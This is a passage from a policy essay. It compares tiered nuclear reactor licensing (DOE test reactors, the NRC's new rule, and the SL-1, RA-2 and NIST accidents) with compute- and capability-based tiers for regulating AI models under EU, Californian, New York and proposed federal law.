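Unity belonged to a separate initiative called Launch Pad, but the Department of Energy (2026) counted it when announcing on 1 July that the president's goal had been met. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the pilot programme reached three reactors without Unity only on the last day, when Aalo-X started up. Of the four reactors that met the deadline, only Ward 250 was outside a national laboratory, and the Department of Energy (2026) called it the first reactor it had authorised at such a site. Groves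 was the fifth reactor to start up, at Oklo's own facility, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

Building and starting so many new reactors so quickly is an achievement, but the first four were all zero-power tests. After the first, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". This claims too much, because a zero-power test only lets engineers check how much fuel the core needs for a chain reaction and how strongly the controls affect it. The core barely heats up and produces almost no fission products, so engineers learn little about cooling, fuel damage or ageing. The headline of Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, added that the hard part comes now.

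The programme also gave two of the companies in the Texas lawsuit much of what they wanted. In April 2025 Valar Atomics complained that the NRC's rules had forced it to launch its first projects overseas. Fourteen months later its reactor started up in Utah. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that the department approved the safety design of Deep Fission, which wants to put reactors a mile underground. Neither company needed a new definition of a utilization facility for these steps, but both will need an NRC licence to sell power commercially unless the law changes.

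### Bringing the evidence to the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) October 2026 rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, is meant to connect the two systems. Under the existing rules, a company with a new type of reactor must show that its safety features work, using either a prototype or a combination of analysis, tests and experience. The new rule adds the option of referring to an earlier authorisation by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The change covers Parts 50, 52 and 53, and the NRC has proposed a similar provision for Part 57.

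The applicant has to identify which parts of the earlier authorisation satisfy which NRC requirements, and show that anything that has changed, including the safety assumptions, also meets those requirements. Under Part 53, the applicant has to consider how the safety features affect one another and the full range of conditions in which they must work.

Suppose a company ran a 1 MW test reactor in a desert for six months and now wants to sell a 15 MW version near a town. Its measurements of how the chain reaction responds to temperature could be very useful if the fuel and core layout are similar. But the larger core would produce 15 times as much decay heat after the same running time, so the company would need new evidence on cooling. It would also need evidence on how the metal ages over 20 years, which the test could not show, and on any flood risk near the town that was absent in the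 desert.

The NRC received 136 comments on the proposed rule, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). In response, it added examples of the information applicants may use. On 23 November it issued guidance on which NRC requirements apply. The guidance is voluntary and covers only selected areas, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

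How much work this saves will depend on how much of the earlier approval NRC reviewers re-examine. Executive Order 14300 directs them to focus "solely" on risks from the new use, without revisiting risks the other department has already addressed. But the NRC has promised to evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. A reviewer who finds a weak assumption in the department's analysis could have trouble both following the order and keeping that promise.

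### Learning by building

Supporters of test reactors argue that developers need to build a reactor before they can know how it behaves. The plaintiffs in the original Texas complaint, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *GOP states sue over regulation of small nuclear reactors by federal government*, said licensing costs stopped companies from building a prototype, collecting data and improving the design several times. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), of the advocacy group ClearPath, consider privately led programmes with government support the fastest way from design to demonstration.

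This is a good argument, especially for designs whose failure rates analysts can so far only estimate. Short tests at low power also limit the harm from a mistake. A 100 kW reactor that runs for ten days uses just over a gram of uranium-235, while a 60 MW reactor uses about 27 kilograms in a year. Engineers can then raise the power in stages as they learn more.

The main worry is that companies will choose the most lenient authority for the first review and then use its approval to limit the second. The Department of Energy had a deadline to meet, and it both selected the companies and approved the reactors that would meet that deadline. Its reviewers may have resisted the pressure, but outsiders have little way to tell. The public might not be able to demand an NRC hearing until after the reactor has run and the company has spent most of its development money. Justice Douglas had the same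 concern about the Lake Erie reactor.

A second approval also provides less protection if the second reviewer relies on the first. Suppose each agency would miss a serious flaw one time in ten. If they worked independently, both would miss it one time in a hundred. If the NRC accepted the department's conclusion without checking, the flaw would still get through one time in ten.

The NRC can avoid much of this problem by treating measurements differently from judgements. A temperature reading from a well-run test is equally useful whichever agency authorised the reactor. The department's opinion that a certain accident isn't credible is much less useful because it concerned a test reactor at a particular site, so NRC reviewers should form their own view. They should also ask for the results of every test, including failed ones, since a company that has run several prototypes will prefer to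 submit data from the best.

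## Whether lighter tiers have been safe and have saved time

Supporters of lighter tiers expect them to save time without putting anyone in more danger. Recent permit reviews help test the claim about time, and accident reports help test the claim about danger. Harm to workers and harm to the public need separate treatment because regulators set the tiers mainly by what an accident could do to the public, but the people most at risk from a small reactor are its workers.

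### Three deaths at SL-1

SL-1 was a 3 MW boiling-water reactor in the Idaho desert, a prototype for power plants at remote Army bases. Combustion Engineering ran it under contract to the Atomic Energy Commission, with a military crew. On the evening of 3 January 1961, during a shutdown that had begun before Christmas, three men were reassembling the control rod drives when the reactor exploded. Two died at once and the third about two hours later.

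The job involved lifting the control rods by hand. The training instructions limited the lift to four inches but gave no reason, according to the investigation board's report, the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961). The board estimated that raising the central rod 16 inches would have started a chain reaction, and that quickly raising it another six to eight inches would have caused a surge like the one that occurred. When engineers later took the reactor apart, they found the rod jammed at a position matching a 20-inch withdrawal, according to General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 Thru July 1962*. They concluded that someone had probably pulled it out by hand, because no other explanation fitted the evidence, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*. Nobody knows why anyone would have done so. For about 4 milliseconds, the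 power reached nearly 20,000 MW, more than 6,000 times the rated level, according to Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*.

The reactor was already in poor condition. Strips of boron, which absorbs neutrons, had been deteriorating, so the core was closer to a chain reaction even when shut down. Control rods had stuck many times. The board thought a prudent operator would have stopped running the reactor until someone had analysed these problems.

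Few outsiders could have insisted on that. The Commission's licensing staff and advisory committee reviewed the design in 1958 but did not have to review the reactor again. Officials from the Commission's Idaho office visited, but their appraisals did not cover the nuclear safety of operations. The office refused a request to raise the power to 8.5 MW, then allowed up to 4.7 MW because it didn't consider that a significant change. On night shifts the crew did routine work without the contractor's supervisors, partly because the Commission wanted to see how a military crew would manage alone. In later discussions with Congress, one speaker called for independent groups to appraise every reactor the Commission owned or licensed, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024).

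More than 100 people responded during the first day. Over the first week, 22 responders received doses of 3 to 27 roentgens, an older unit roughly equal to one rem for gamma rays.

Few people lived nearby. Forrest Western, a member of the board, estimated what the accident would have done in a populated area and thought it unlikely that any neighbour would unavoidably have received more than 0.5 rem. But his estimate assumed that people would leave promptly. The fence was 120 feet from the reactor, and the dose rate there from the wrecked core was about 0.6 rem an hour. Someone who stayed at the fence would have reached 1 rem, the present accident criterion for research reactors, in about an hour and 40 minutes. Farmers might also have had to throw away milk and vegetables.

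With its fence that close, SL-1 would have failed today's test, but only if the analyst had thought of this accident. The dose rate at 2,000 feet was below 0.002 rem an hour, so the reactor could have passed on a larger site, though its crew would have been no safer.

### A fatal surge at a 0.1-watt reactor

RA-2 was a critical assembly near Buenos Aires with a rated power of 0.1 watt. Physicists had used it since 1966 to test different arrangements of fuel. On 23 September 1983 an operator was alone beside it, rearranging the core for an experiment. The procedure called for draining all the water first, because water helps sustain the chain reaction, but some remained. Two fuel elements that no longer belonged in the core were still touching the graphite around it. The operator began to insert two more elements without their neutron-absorbing cadmium plates. The reaction surged when the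 second was partway in.

The core released about 10 megajoules within a few tens of milliseconds, according to the Argentine investigation, translated in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-66, Supplement 1* (1984). At its rated power, the assembly would have taken more than three years to produce that much energy.

The operator absorbed about 2,000 rads of gamma radiation and 1,700 rads of neutrons, and died two days later. One rad of gamma radiation equals about one rem, and a rad of neutrons does more damage. Two people in the control room received about 35 rads each, and 15 others received smaller doses.

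No supervisor or safety official was present or had agreed to the work. The investigators also said that the assembly's 17 years without an incident had made staff overconfident about minor jobs.

This accident is a strong argument against exempting reactors from licensing because of low power alone. A threshold of 100 W would have exempted RA-2, which operated at a thousandth of that power. RA-2 was dangerous because one person could rearrange its core by hand into an unsafe shape. An exemption for tiny reactors should therefore require a fixed core as well as low power and little excess reactivity.

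### Melted fuel at a 20 MW reactor

The reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is in the strictest American class for non-power reactors. Its operators refuel it about eight times a year. They could not see whether each of the 30 fuel elements had locked into place, so they checked with long tools from above. On 4 January 2021 they left one unlatched. The element later shifted and came to rest at an angle, a few inches too high, where too little cooling water could flow through it.

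The operators restarted the reactor on 3 February. The power suddenly fell from about 17 MW to about 10 MW, although nobody had touched the controls. Radiation monitors triggered an automatic shutdown ninety seconds later, by which time part of the fuel element had melted.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022) lists seven apparent violations by NIST. NIST had introduced new refuelling tools whose dimensions made the latch checks unreliable, and its procedures did not ensure that operators latched every fuel element. The start-up procedure required operators to watch for abnormal readings but gave little guidance on recognising them. Some emergency equipment was unsuitable, including portable meters that could not measure the radiation levels inside the building.

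Even so, the accident did very little radiological harm. Six workers had to be decontaminated before going home. All staff doses stayed well within the limits and below the estimate for the maximum hypothetical accident, so in this case that estimate was a valid upper bound. Federal specialists calculated a dose of at most 0.008 millirem at the emergency planning boundary, 400 metres away.

The main harm was to research. About 3,000 researchers use the reactor each year, and it stayed shut for 25 months. In October 2021 NIST asked for permission to restart, but it first had to clean the cooling system, retrain operators and improve its procedures. According to Newton's *NBSR Recovery* (2023), NIST could not be sure of removing every fragment of fuel, so it applied to run the reactor with a small amount of debris inside. The NRC agreed in February 2023 and authorised the restart on 9 March,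 according to its *Event at the National Institute of Standards and Technology*. An August 2022 order also required NIST to assess its safety culture and set up a panel to monitor it.

#### What the inspectors missed

The reactor was already in the strictest class, so stricter classification would not necessarily have prevented the accident. But the NRC's inspections were too limited even by the agency's own standards, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023).

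In the five years before the accident at NIST, NRC inspectors never watched operators check the latches, although they had at least three opportunities a year. They observed an average of 14 activities a year there, while the guidance called for about 37. A refuelling takes about 12 hours, but the inspection programme allowed four hours for inspecting everything to do with fuel movement. The NRC had about four qualified inspectors for 30 reactors and had not substantially revised the safety inspection programme since 2004.

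NIST's own records also contained warnings. Staff had found nine unlatched fuel elements between 1981 and 2009, and at least four partly latched ones between 2016 and 2020. In 2019 NIST's safety committee reported complacency. One NRC official told the Inspector General's investigators that the refuelling procedure referred to an alignment mark that didn't exist. An inspector could discover this only by watching the work or talking to the people who did it.

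NRC oversight also fell short at reactors other than NIST's. At the four other reactors then in the group of 2 MW or more, inspectors watched fuel being moved in only one of 20 annual inspection rounds from 2018 to 2022. At another research reactor, the NRC took no action on damaged fuel for at least five years, even though its inspectors had described the damage.

Better inspection would have taken about 24 hours of an inspector's time a year, enough to watch two full refuellings. It might not have prevented this accident, because the inspector would still have missed the other six. But NIST's investigators found from video that operators had turned the checking tool in the wrong direction, and an inspector in the room would have had a reasonable chance of noticing that mistake.

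### Workers and neighbours

| | SL-1 (1961) | RA-2 (1983) | NIST (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 3 MW | 0.1 W | 20 MW |
| Immediate cause | Control rod pulled too far | Unsafe rearrangement of fuel | Unlatched fuel element |
| Deaths | 3 workers | 1 worker | None |
| Other people on site | 22 responders with 3 to 27 roentgens | 17 people with up to about 35 rads | Doses well within limits |
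| Public dose | Probably no more than 0.5 rem with prompt evacuation | None reported | Less than 0.0005 rem |

Rated power did not predict the danger to workers, since someone died at the smallest reactor and nobody was hurt at the largest. Both fatal accidents happened while people were handling the core of a reactor that was supposed to be shut down. Calculating the radiation dose at the site fence would not have revealed that risk.

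Worker protection therefore shouldn't become lighter just because the public is safe. Design can provide some of it. The IAEA now requires every research reactor to stay shut down even if one part of its shutdown system fails, so a reactor like SL-1, which one rod could start, would not comply. The rest depends on how people work, such as having a second qualified person present whenever someone moves fuel.

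Neither SL-1 nor RA-2 had an NRC licence, so the deaths there are not evidence that the NRC's lighter tiers have failed. They are better evidence of what can happen at a small reactor when nobody independent checks routine work. The accident at NIST is more relevant to the NRC's tiers, and it suggests that protection of the public was sound but oversight was too light.

### How much a clean record proves

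The wider American record looks good. SL-1 is the only known fatal reactor accident in the United States, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report*. The country now has 31 research and test reactors operating, and about 80 others have been decommissioned since 1958. If all 111 ran for an average of 27 years, they have accumulated about 3,000 reactor-years without a fatal reactor accident.

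Non-fatal accidents have been more common. *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* describes one that damaged the Westinghouse Testing Reactor in April 1960, nine months before the SL-1 accident. Evans's *A Review of Criticality Accidents Within the European Community* reports unplanned chain reactions at critical facilities in Saclay, France, and Mol, Belgium. The one at Saclay also began when someone withdrew a control rod.

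Even 3,000 reactor-years without a fatal accident would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly risk per reactor is below about 1 in 1,000. This follows from the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the yearly risk at about 3/n after n reactor-years without a fatal accident. If each reactor has a yearly chance p of such an accident, the chance of n reactor-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

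For 3,000 reactor-years, the upper limit on the risk of a fatal accident is 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, today's 31 reactors would have a fatal accident about every 32 years. A fleet of 2,235 microreactors, one for each applicant the NRC expects under Part 57, would have about two a year. The true risk is probably much lower, but the accident count alone can't show that. To demonstrate a risk below 1 in 100,000, the regulator would need 300,000 reactor-years without a fatal accident, which would take the 31 reactors almost 9,700 years.

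A single reactor's record is even weaker evidence. After 17 years without an incident, RA-2's operators could have ruled out only accidents more frequent than about one every six years. The NIST reactor started up in 1967. Even if its first 53 years had been free of serious accidents, the same calculation would have ruled out only accidents more frequent than about one every 18 years.

The calculation also assumes that all the reactors are alike and stay that way, which would not be true of microreactors with new fuels.

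The safety record can't show that light regulation works, either. A 5-watt reactor could hardly harm its neighbours however badly its owner ran it, so the lack of public harm mostly reflects how little radioactive material it contains. Small failures are a better test of oversight because there are more of them. NIST had recorded at least 13 unlatched or partly latched fuel elements before one melted, and a regulator that counted such events would have had reason to worry years earlier.

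### Recent construction permits

The NRC issued construction permits for three non-power projects in 2023 and 2024. Kairos Power's Hermes and Hermes 2, in Tennessee, are test reactors with solid TRISO fuel and molten salt coolant. The third is a liquid-fuelled research reactor at Abilene Christian University in Texas. The NRC (2024) described it as the first research reactor project it had approved for construction in decades.

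| | Hermes | Abilene | Hermes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal power | 35 MW | 1 MW | Two reactors of 35 MW |
| Application | September–October 2021 | August 2022 | July 2023 |
| NRC accepts it for review | November 2021 | November 2022 | September 2023 |
| Construction permit | December 2023 | September 2024 | November 2024 |
| Time from first filing | 26 months | 25 months | 16 months |

The Hermes dates come from the NRC's lists of application documents, including its *Construction Permit Application Review Documents for Hermes*. The dates for the other projects come from the NRC's *MSRR* page, World Nuclear News' *Construction permit granted for molten salt research reactor* and GAIN's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for the Kairos Power Hermes 2 Project*.

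The lighter class probably saved Abilene some time at the end of its review. Hermes and Hermes 2 needed a mandatory hearing, and their permits came about six and four months after the NRC staff finished the safety evaluations. Abilene, as a research reactor, needed no hearing and received its permit on the same day as its safety evaluation. Part of the Hermes delay came from its environmental review, which ended two months after the safety evaluation.

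But the total review took almost as long for Abilene as for Hermes, a reactor 35 times as powerful. The NRC had to resolve several technical issues with the unfamiliar design, and the university updated its application in November 2023 and again in July 2024. The NRC issued the permit two months after the last update, slightly ahead of schedule and within its published resource estimate.

Reviewing a similar design again seems to have saved more time than a lighter class did. Hermes and Hermes 2 were both test reactors, but Hermes 2, a near-copy, took ten months less. The staff completed its safety review in 12 months, four months early, according to GAIN's *NRC Issues Safety Evaluation Supporting the Construction Permit Application*, and used about 60% fewer resources, Nuclear Engineering International reported. NRC chair Christopher Hanson attributed the speed to applying conclusions from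 earlier reviews, according to the NRC (2024). Hermes 2 still took 14 months from acceptance to a construction permit, longer than the 6 to 12 months the NRC hopes to need for an operating licence under Part 57.

#### Comparison with power reactors

Older reviews of power reactors took much longer. A utility applied in March 2008 to build two large reactors at Vogtle, Georgia, and received its licences in February 2012. Those licences also covered operation, so the four years are not directly comparable with the time for a construction permit.

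The gap is much smaller in more recent reviews. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a power reactor of about 345 MW (electric) in Wyoming, and NRC staff finished the safety evaluation in 20 months, about as long as they took for Hermes. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied for its Clinch River permit in May 2025 and received the staff's recommendation within about 14 months. A power station may therefore get through review faster than a 1 MW university reactor did two years earlier.

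The main difference may be political, because since 2025 the NRC has had to meet the executive order's 18-month limit. Nobody can tell how quickly it would have reviewed Abilene or Hermes under that limit. The applicants also differed, since a large utility can assign a team of licensing specialists to answer the NRC's questions, while a university may have very few.

Calendar time is an imperfect measure because it ignores how many people work on a review. Two reviewers working for two years cost less than ten working for one. Counting from the application also leaves out earlier contact with the regulator. Abilene told the NRC of its plans in March 2020, 29 months before it applied. All three non-power projects also still needed operating licences after their construction permits. A fair test would send the same design through two tiers at the same time, which no developer has a reason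 to do.

### Designing to a threshold

Abilene's reactor was rated at exactly 1 MW, just within the old limit for liquid-fuelled research reactors, so it avoided the extra procedures for a testing facility. The university may have chosen that rating to stay in the lighter class.

The match suggests a motive but doesn't prove it. A small experimental reactor is cheaper to build and easier to cool, and 1 MW is a round number. Missouri's reactor is exactly at the old 10 MW limit and Rhode Island's is exactly at 2 MW, but engineers and regulators both like round numbers, so some matches would occur by chance.

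The Davis reactor moved to the lighter inspection programme when its licence renewal reduced its licensed power from above 2 MW to 1 MW. Lighter inspection may not have been the motive, because the reduction also removed the need for emergency cooling, which would have been a good enough reason by itself.

If a threshold did influence Abilene, the lower power probably made the reactor safer. But a 1 MW reactor provides less evidence about a large commercial plant, so the developer might later need another test reactor in between. The 1 MW limit has now gone. If the designers of the next few liquid-fuelled reactors choose 3 or 5 MW, the old limit probably did keep the power of some designs down.

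### Delays for reactors already running

Before 1975, the US regulator renewed research reactor licences through a simple administrative amendment. That year, lawyers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that a renewal was much like issuing a new licence, so reviews became almost as broad as the original ones. In late 2001, the NRC postponed many renewals to work on security after the September 11 attacks, and a backlog built up.

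The commissioners and others complained about both the backlog and the burden of the renewal process, according to the NRC's *Non-Power Reactor (NPR) License Renewal Rulemaking* (2012). In March 2009 the Commission told its staff to finish the outstanding reviews within 18 months. Later that year the staff introduced the shorter review for reactors below 2 MW, a group that included 26 facilities. Open-ended licences did not follow until 2025.

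Until 2009, research reactors benefited little from being in a lighter tier when they renewed their licenses. Their low hazard may even have made the delays worse, because an agency short of staff can justify postponing work on the least dangerous reactors.

Such delays can also affect safety. In 2008 the University of Texas asked the NRC to let it use aluminium-clad fuel as well as the stainless-steel-clad fuel its licence specified. It made another request in 2010 and withdrew it in 2012. In those four years the NRC neither formally accepted the requests for review nor decided on them. The university later ran its reactor for nine months with two aluminium-clad elements before telling the NRC, which issued a notice of violation in 2023. Inspectors found no damage to the fuel, but the university had been using the temperature limit for steel cladding, which is too high for aluminium.

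## Sorting AI models by compute or capability

AI regulators also have to choose a model's tier before anyone has done the analysis that would justify it. Developers train an AI model on large amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. They can't fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and users often find further abilities after release. Lawmakers therefore sort models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which developers can estimate before training starts.

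For language models, engineers often use this approximation:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros). If 10,000 AI chips each performed 400 trillion operations a second, the training would last about five weeks. This model would be above the European Union's main threshold of 10²⁵ operations but well below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York.

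### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) normally put a model in the lower tier if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside both tiers, even at 10²⁴ operations, because it can do just one thing. Developers in the lower tier mainly have to document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

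The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as amended to July 2026, still has that figure. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also place a model in this tier if it is below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact.

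A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the developer to argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer and require arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The developer must follow the stricter rules while it waits for an answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

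The developer can't leave the stricter tier by pointing to its model's safeguards. According to the guidelines, a model with safeguards still poses the risk that the safeguards are meant to reduce. The reasoning behind a bounding accident is similar, in that the analyst assumes that barriers have failed.

However, the standard for high-impact capabilities changes as other models improve, whereas nuclear regulators don't reclassify a reactor because someone else has built a larger one. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not read this as a fixed level. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore leave the stricter tier once enough other models had surpassed it, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

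Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Commission has been slower to update the threshold. The law requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, also calls for benchmarks of capability. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months and found no commitment to change the threshold. The Commission had already given low priority to its rules on designating models, according to an internal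 document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). If many developers now ask for exceptions, officials will have to compare capabilities case by case, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which continue a model's training to improve its behaviour or skills. A developer above the threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must also write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

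New York's RAISE Act now has the same two tests. An earlier version defined large developers by compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
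|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Other test | The Commission can designate smaller models | Revenue over $500 million brings more duties | Revenue over $500 million brings more duties |
| Can a developer rebut the threshold? | Yes | No | No |
| Main duty in the top tier | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
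| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The final text of the New York law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also requires smaller companies that train a model above the compute threshold to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But the civil penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers, so the state would have little means of enforcing the reporting duty against smaller companies.

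Three more demanding bills were before Congress in early December 2026. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would rely on independent organisations to check models and would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would also use independent organisations, but would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
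- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models above 10²⁶ operations, including later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that, among developers of these models, the requirements varied with the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan, who cosponsored that version, has since revised the bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored it, has not formally joined the revised bill.

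Companies already face some pressure from the executive branch. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the administration's current practice of approving releases. They also report that a White House body has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### Compute as a first filter

The best-known defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024). It argues that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and therefore potentially more dangerous. Compute is also easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can partly check it against hardware and cloud records. The high cost of large training runs keeps universities and small companies out of the stricter tier. Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold used only as a first filter, to select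 models for evaluation. The evaluations would then determine which precautions each model needs.

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) replied that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B a year later with, by the formula above, only about a fifth of the compute. Hooker added that developers can improve a model after training, or let it use more computation on each answer. She preferred thresholds that adjust automatically to the models on the market, and a risk index that combines several measures.

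Better training methods alone can make a fixed compute threshold obsolete. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, if a model took 10²⁵ operations to train in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, an equally capable model would take about 4 × 10²³ in December 2026, far below the threshold.

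The same compute threshold therefore covers many models that are no longer near the frontier, which wastes regulators' time, and misses small new models that can do what only the largest could do in 2023. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. Nuclear regulators don't have this difficulty with thermal power, because a megawatt-day of heat always uses up about the same amount of uranium-235.

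Events since 2024 have supported both papers. Hooker was right about computation after training. Many recent models work through a problem at length before answering, and in 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and mostly weaker model. The American laws count reinforcement learning, which is part of this shift, but not the computation a model uses to answer questions. Lawmakers have mostly given compute the limited role that Heim and Koessler proposed. Even the Commission's guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy", and no law uses it to decide whether a model is safe.

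Compute is still useful for deciding whom to question first, because a company can't train a model with 10²⁶ operations by accident and few can afford to. But a model below the threshold gets no closer look unless someone notices a problem, and only the EU law has a clear route for moving it into the higher category.

Legislators also have to decide who may change the threshold. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 set it at 10²⁶ and would have required Congress to approve any new definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would protect companies from sudden changes, but a threshold that becomes outdated within two years needs a faster procedure.

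### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed regulating large developers as organisations. A company would enter the stricter tier based on a characteristic such as its annual spending on AI research and development. They argued that many risks come from how a company works, including how it guards, tests and internally uses its models. A rule about one model can miss these risks, especially if the company builds its products from several smaller models.

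The revenue tests in California and New York are only a partial solution, because revenue measures sales rather than hazard. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train the world's most capable model and remain in the lighter tier. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with this by also counting development spending, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill.

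Nuclear regulators look at both the reactor and its operator. The NRC licenses a particular reactor, but the unlatched fuel element at the National Institute of Standards and Technology showed how much depends on the people running it. Entity-based rules would suit operator failures like this well. They would do less about a small company that makes a dangerous model cheaply by building on someone else's work, which will get easier as costs fall.

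### Capability and risk thresholds

Large developers have their own tiers, based on what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" level for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level for those that could open new ones. The company needs adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too.

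These thresholds are closer to the hazard than compute is, but harder to apply. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security and safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that Anthropic hadn't established that the model had passed the relevant threshold for help with weapons, but could no longer rule this out. In November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met another threshold, for AI that accelerates AI research. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

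In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished capability thresholds, which are levels of skill, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm can be. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable.

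As an invented example, suppose 20 groups a year would try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so that one attack would succeed about every 500 years. If a model raised each group's chance to 1 in 1,000, there would be one about every 50 years, and a regulator that tolerated one in 100 years would reject the model. But if the number of groups could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the rate with the model could be anywhere from one attack in 500 years to one in five. Testing the model more thoroughly wouldn't narrow that range, because it comes from uncertainty about how many groups would try.

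The New York law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't give a probability. Large developers must describe the capability thresholds they use, but they choose the thresholds themselves.

Campaign groups objected to this freedom in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). They asked Congress to let the government set binding standards, arguing that companies can't be trusted to write their own. The developers' best reply is that they understand their models better than any agency and can revise a policy within weeks. Both points are fair, and they suggest letting developers propose thresholds, subject to a regulator's approval. Without that approval, a company under commercial pressure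 could raise its threshold just before a model reached it.

### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

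Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a 1 in 8 chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor would have a lower perplexity. An advantage of perplexity over compute is that it measures the result of training. If a new method produced a better predictor with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity would still be lower.

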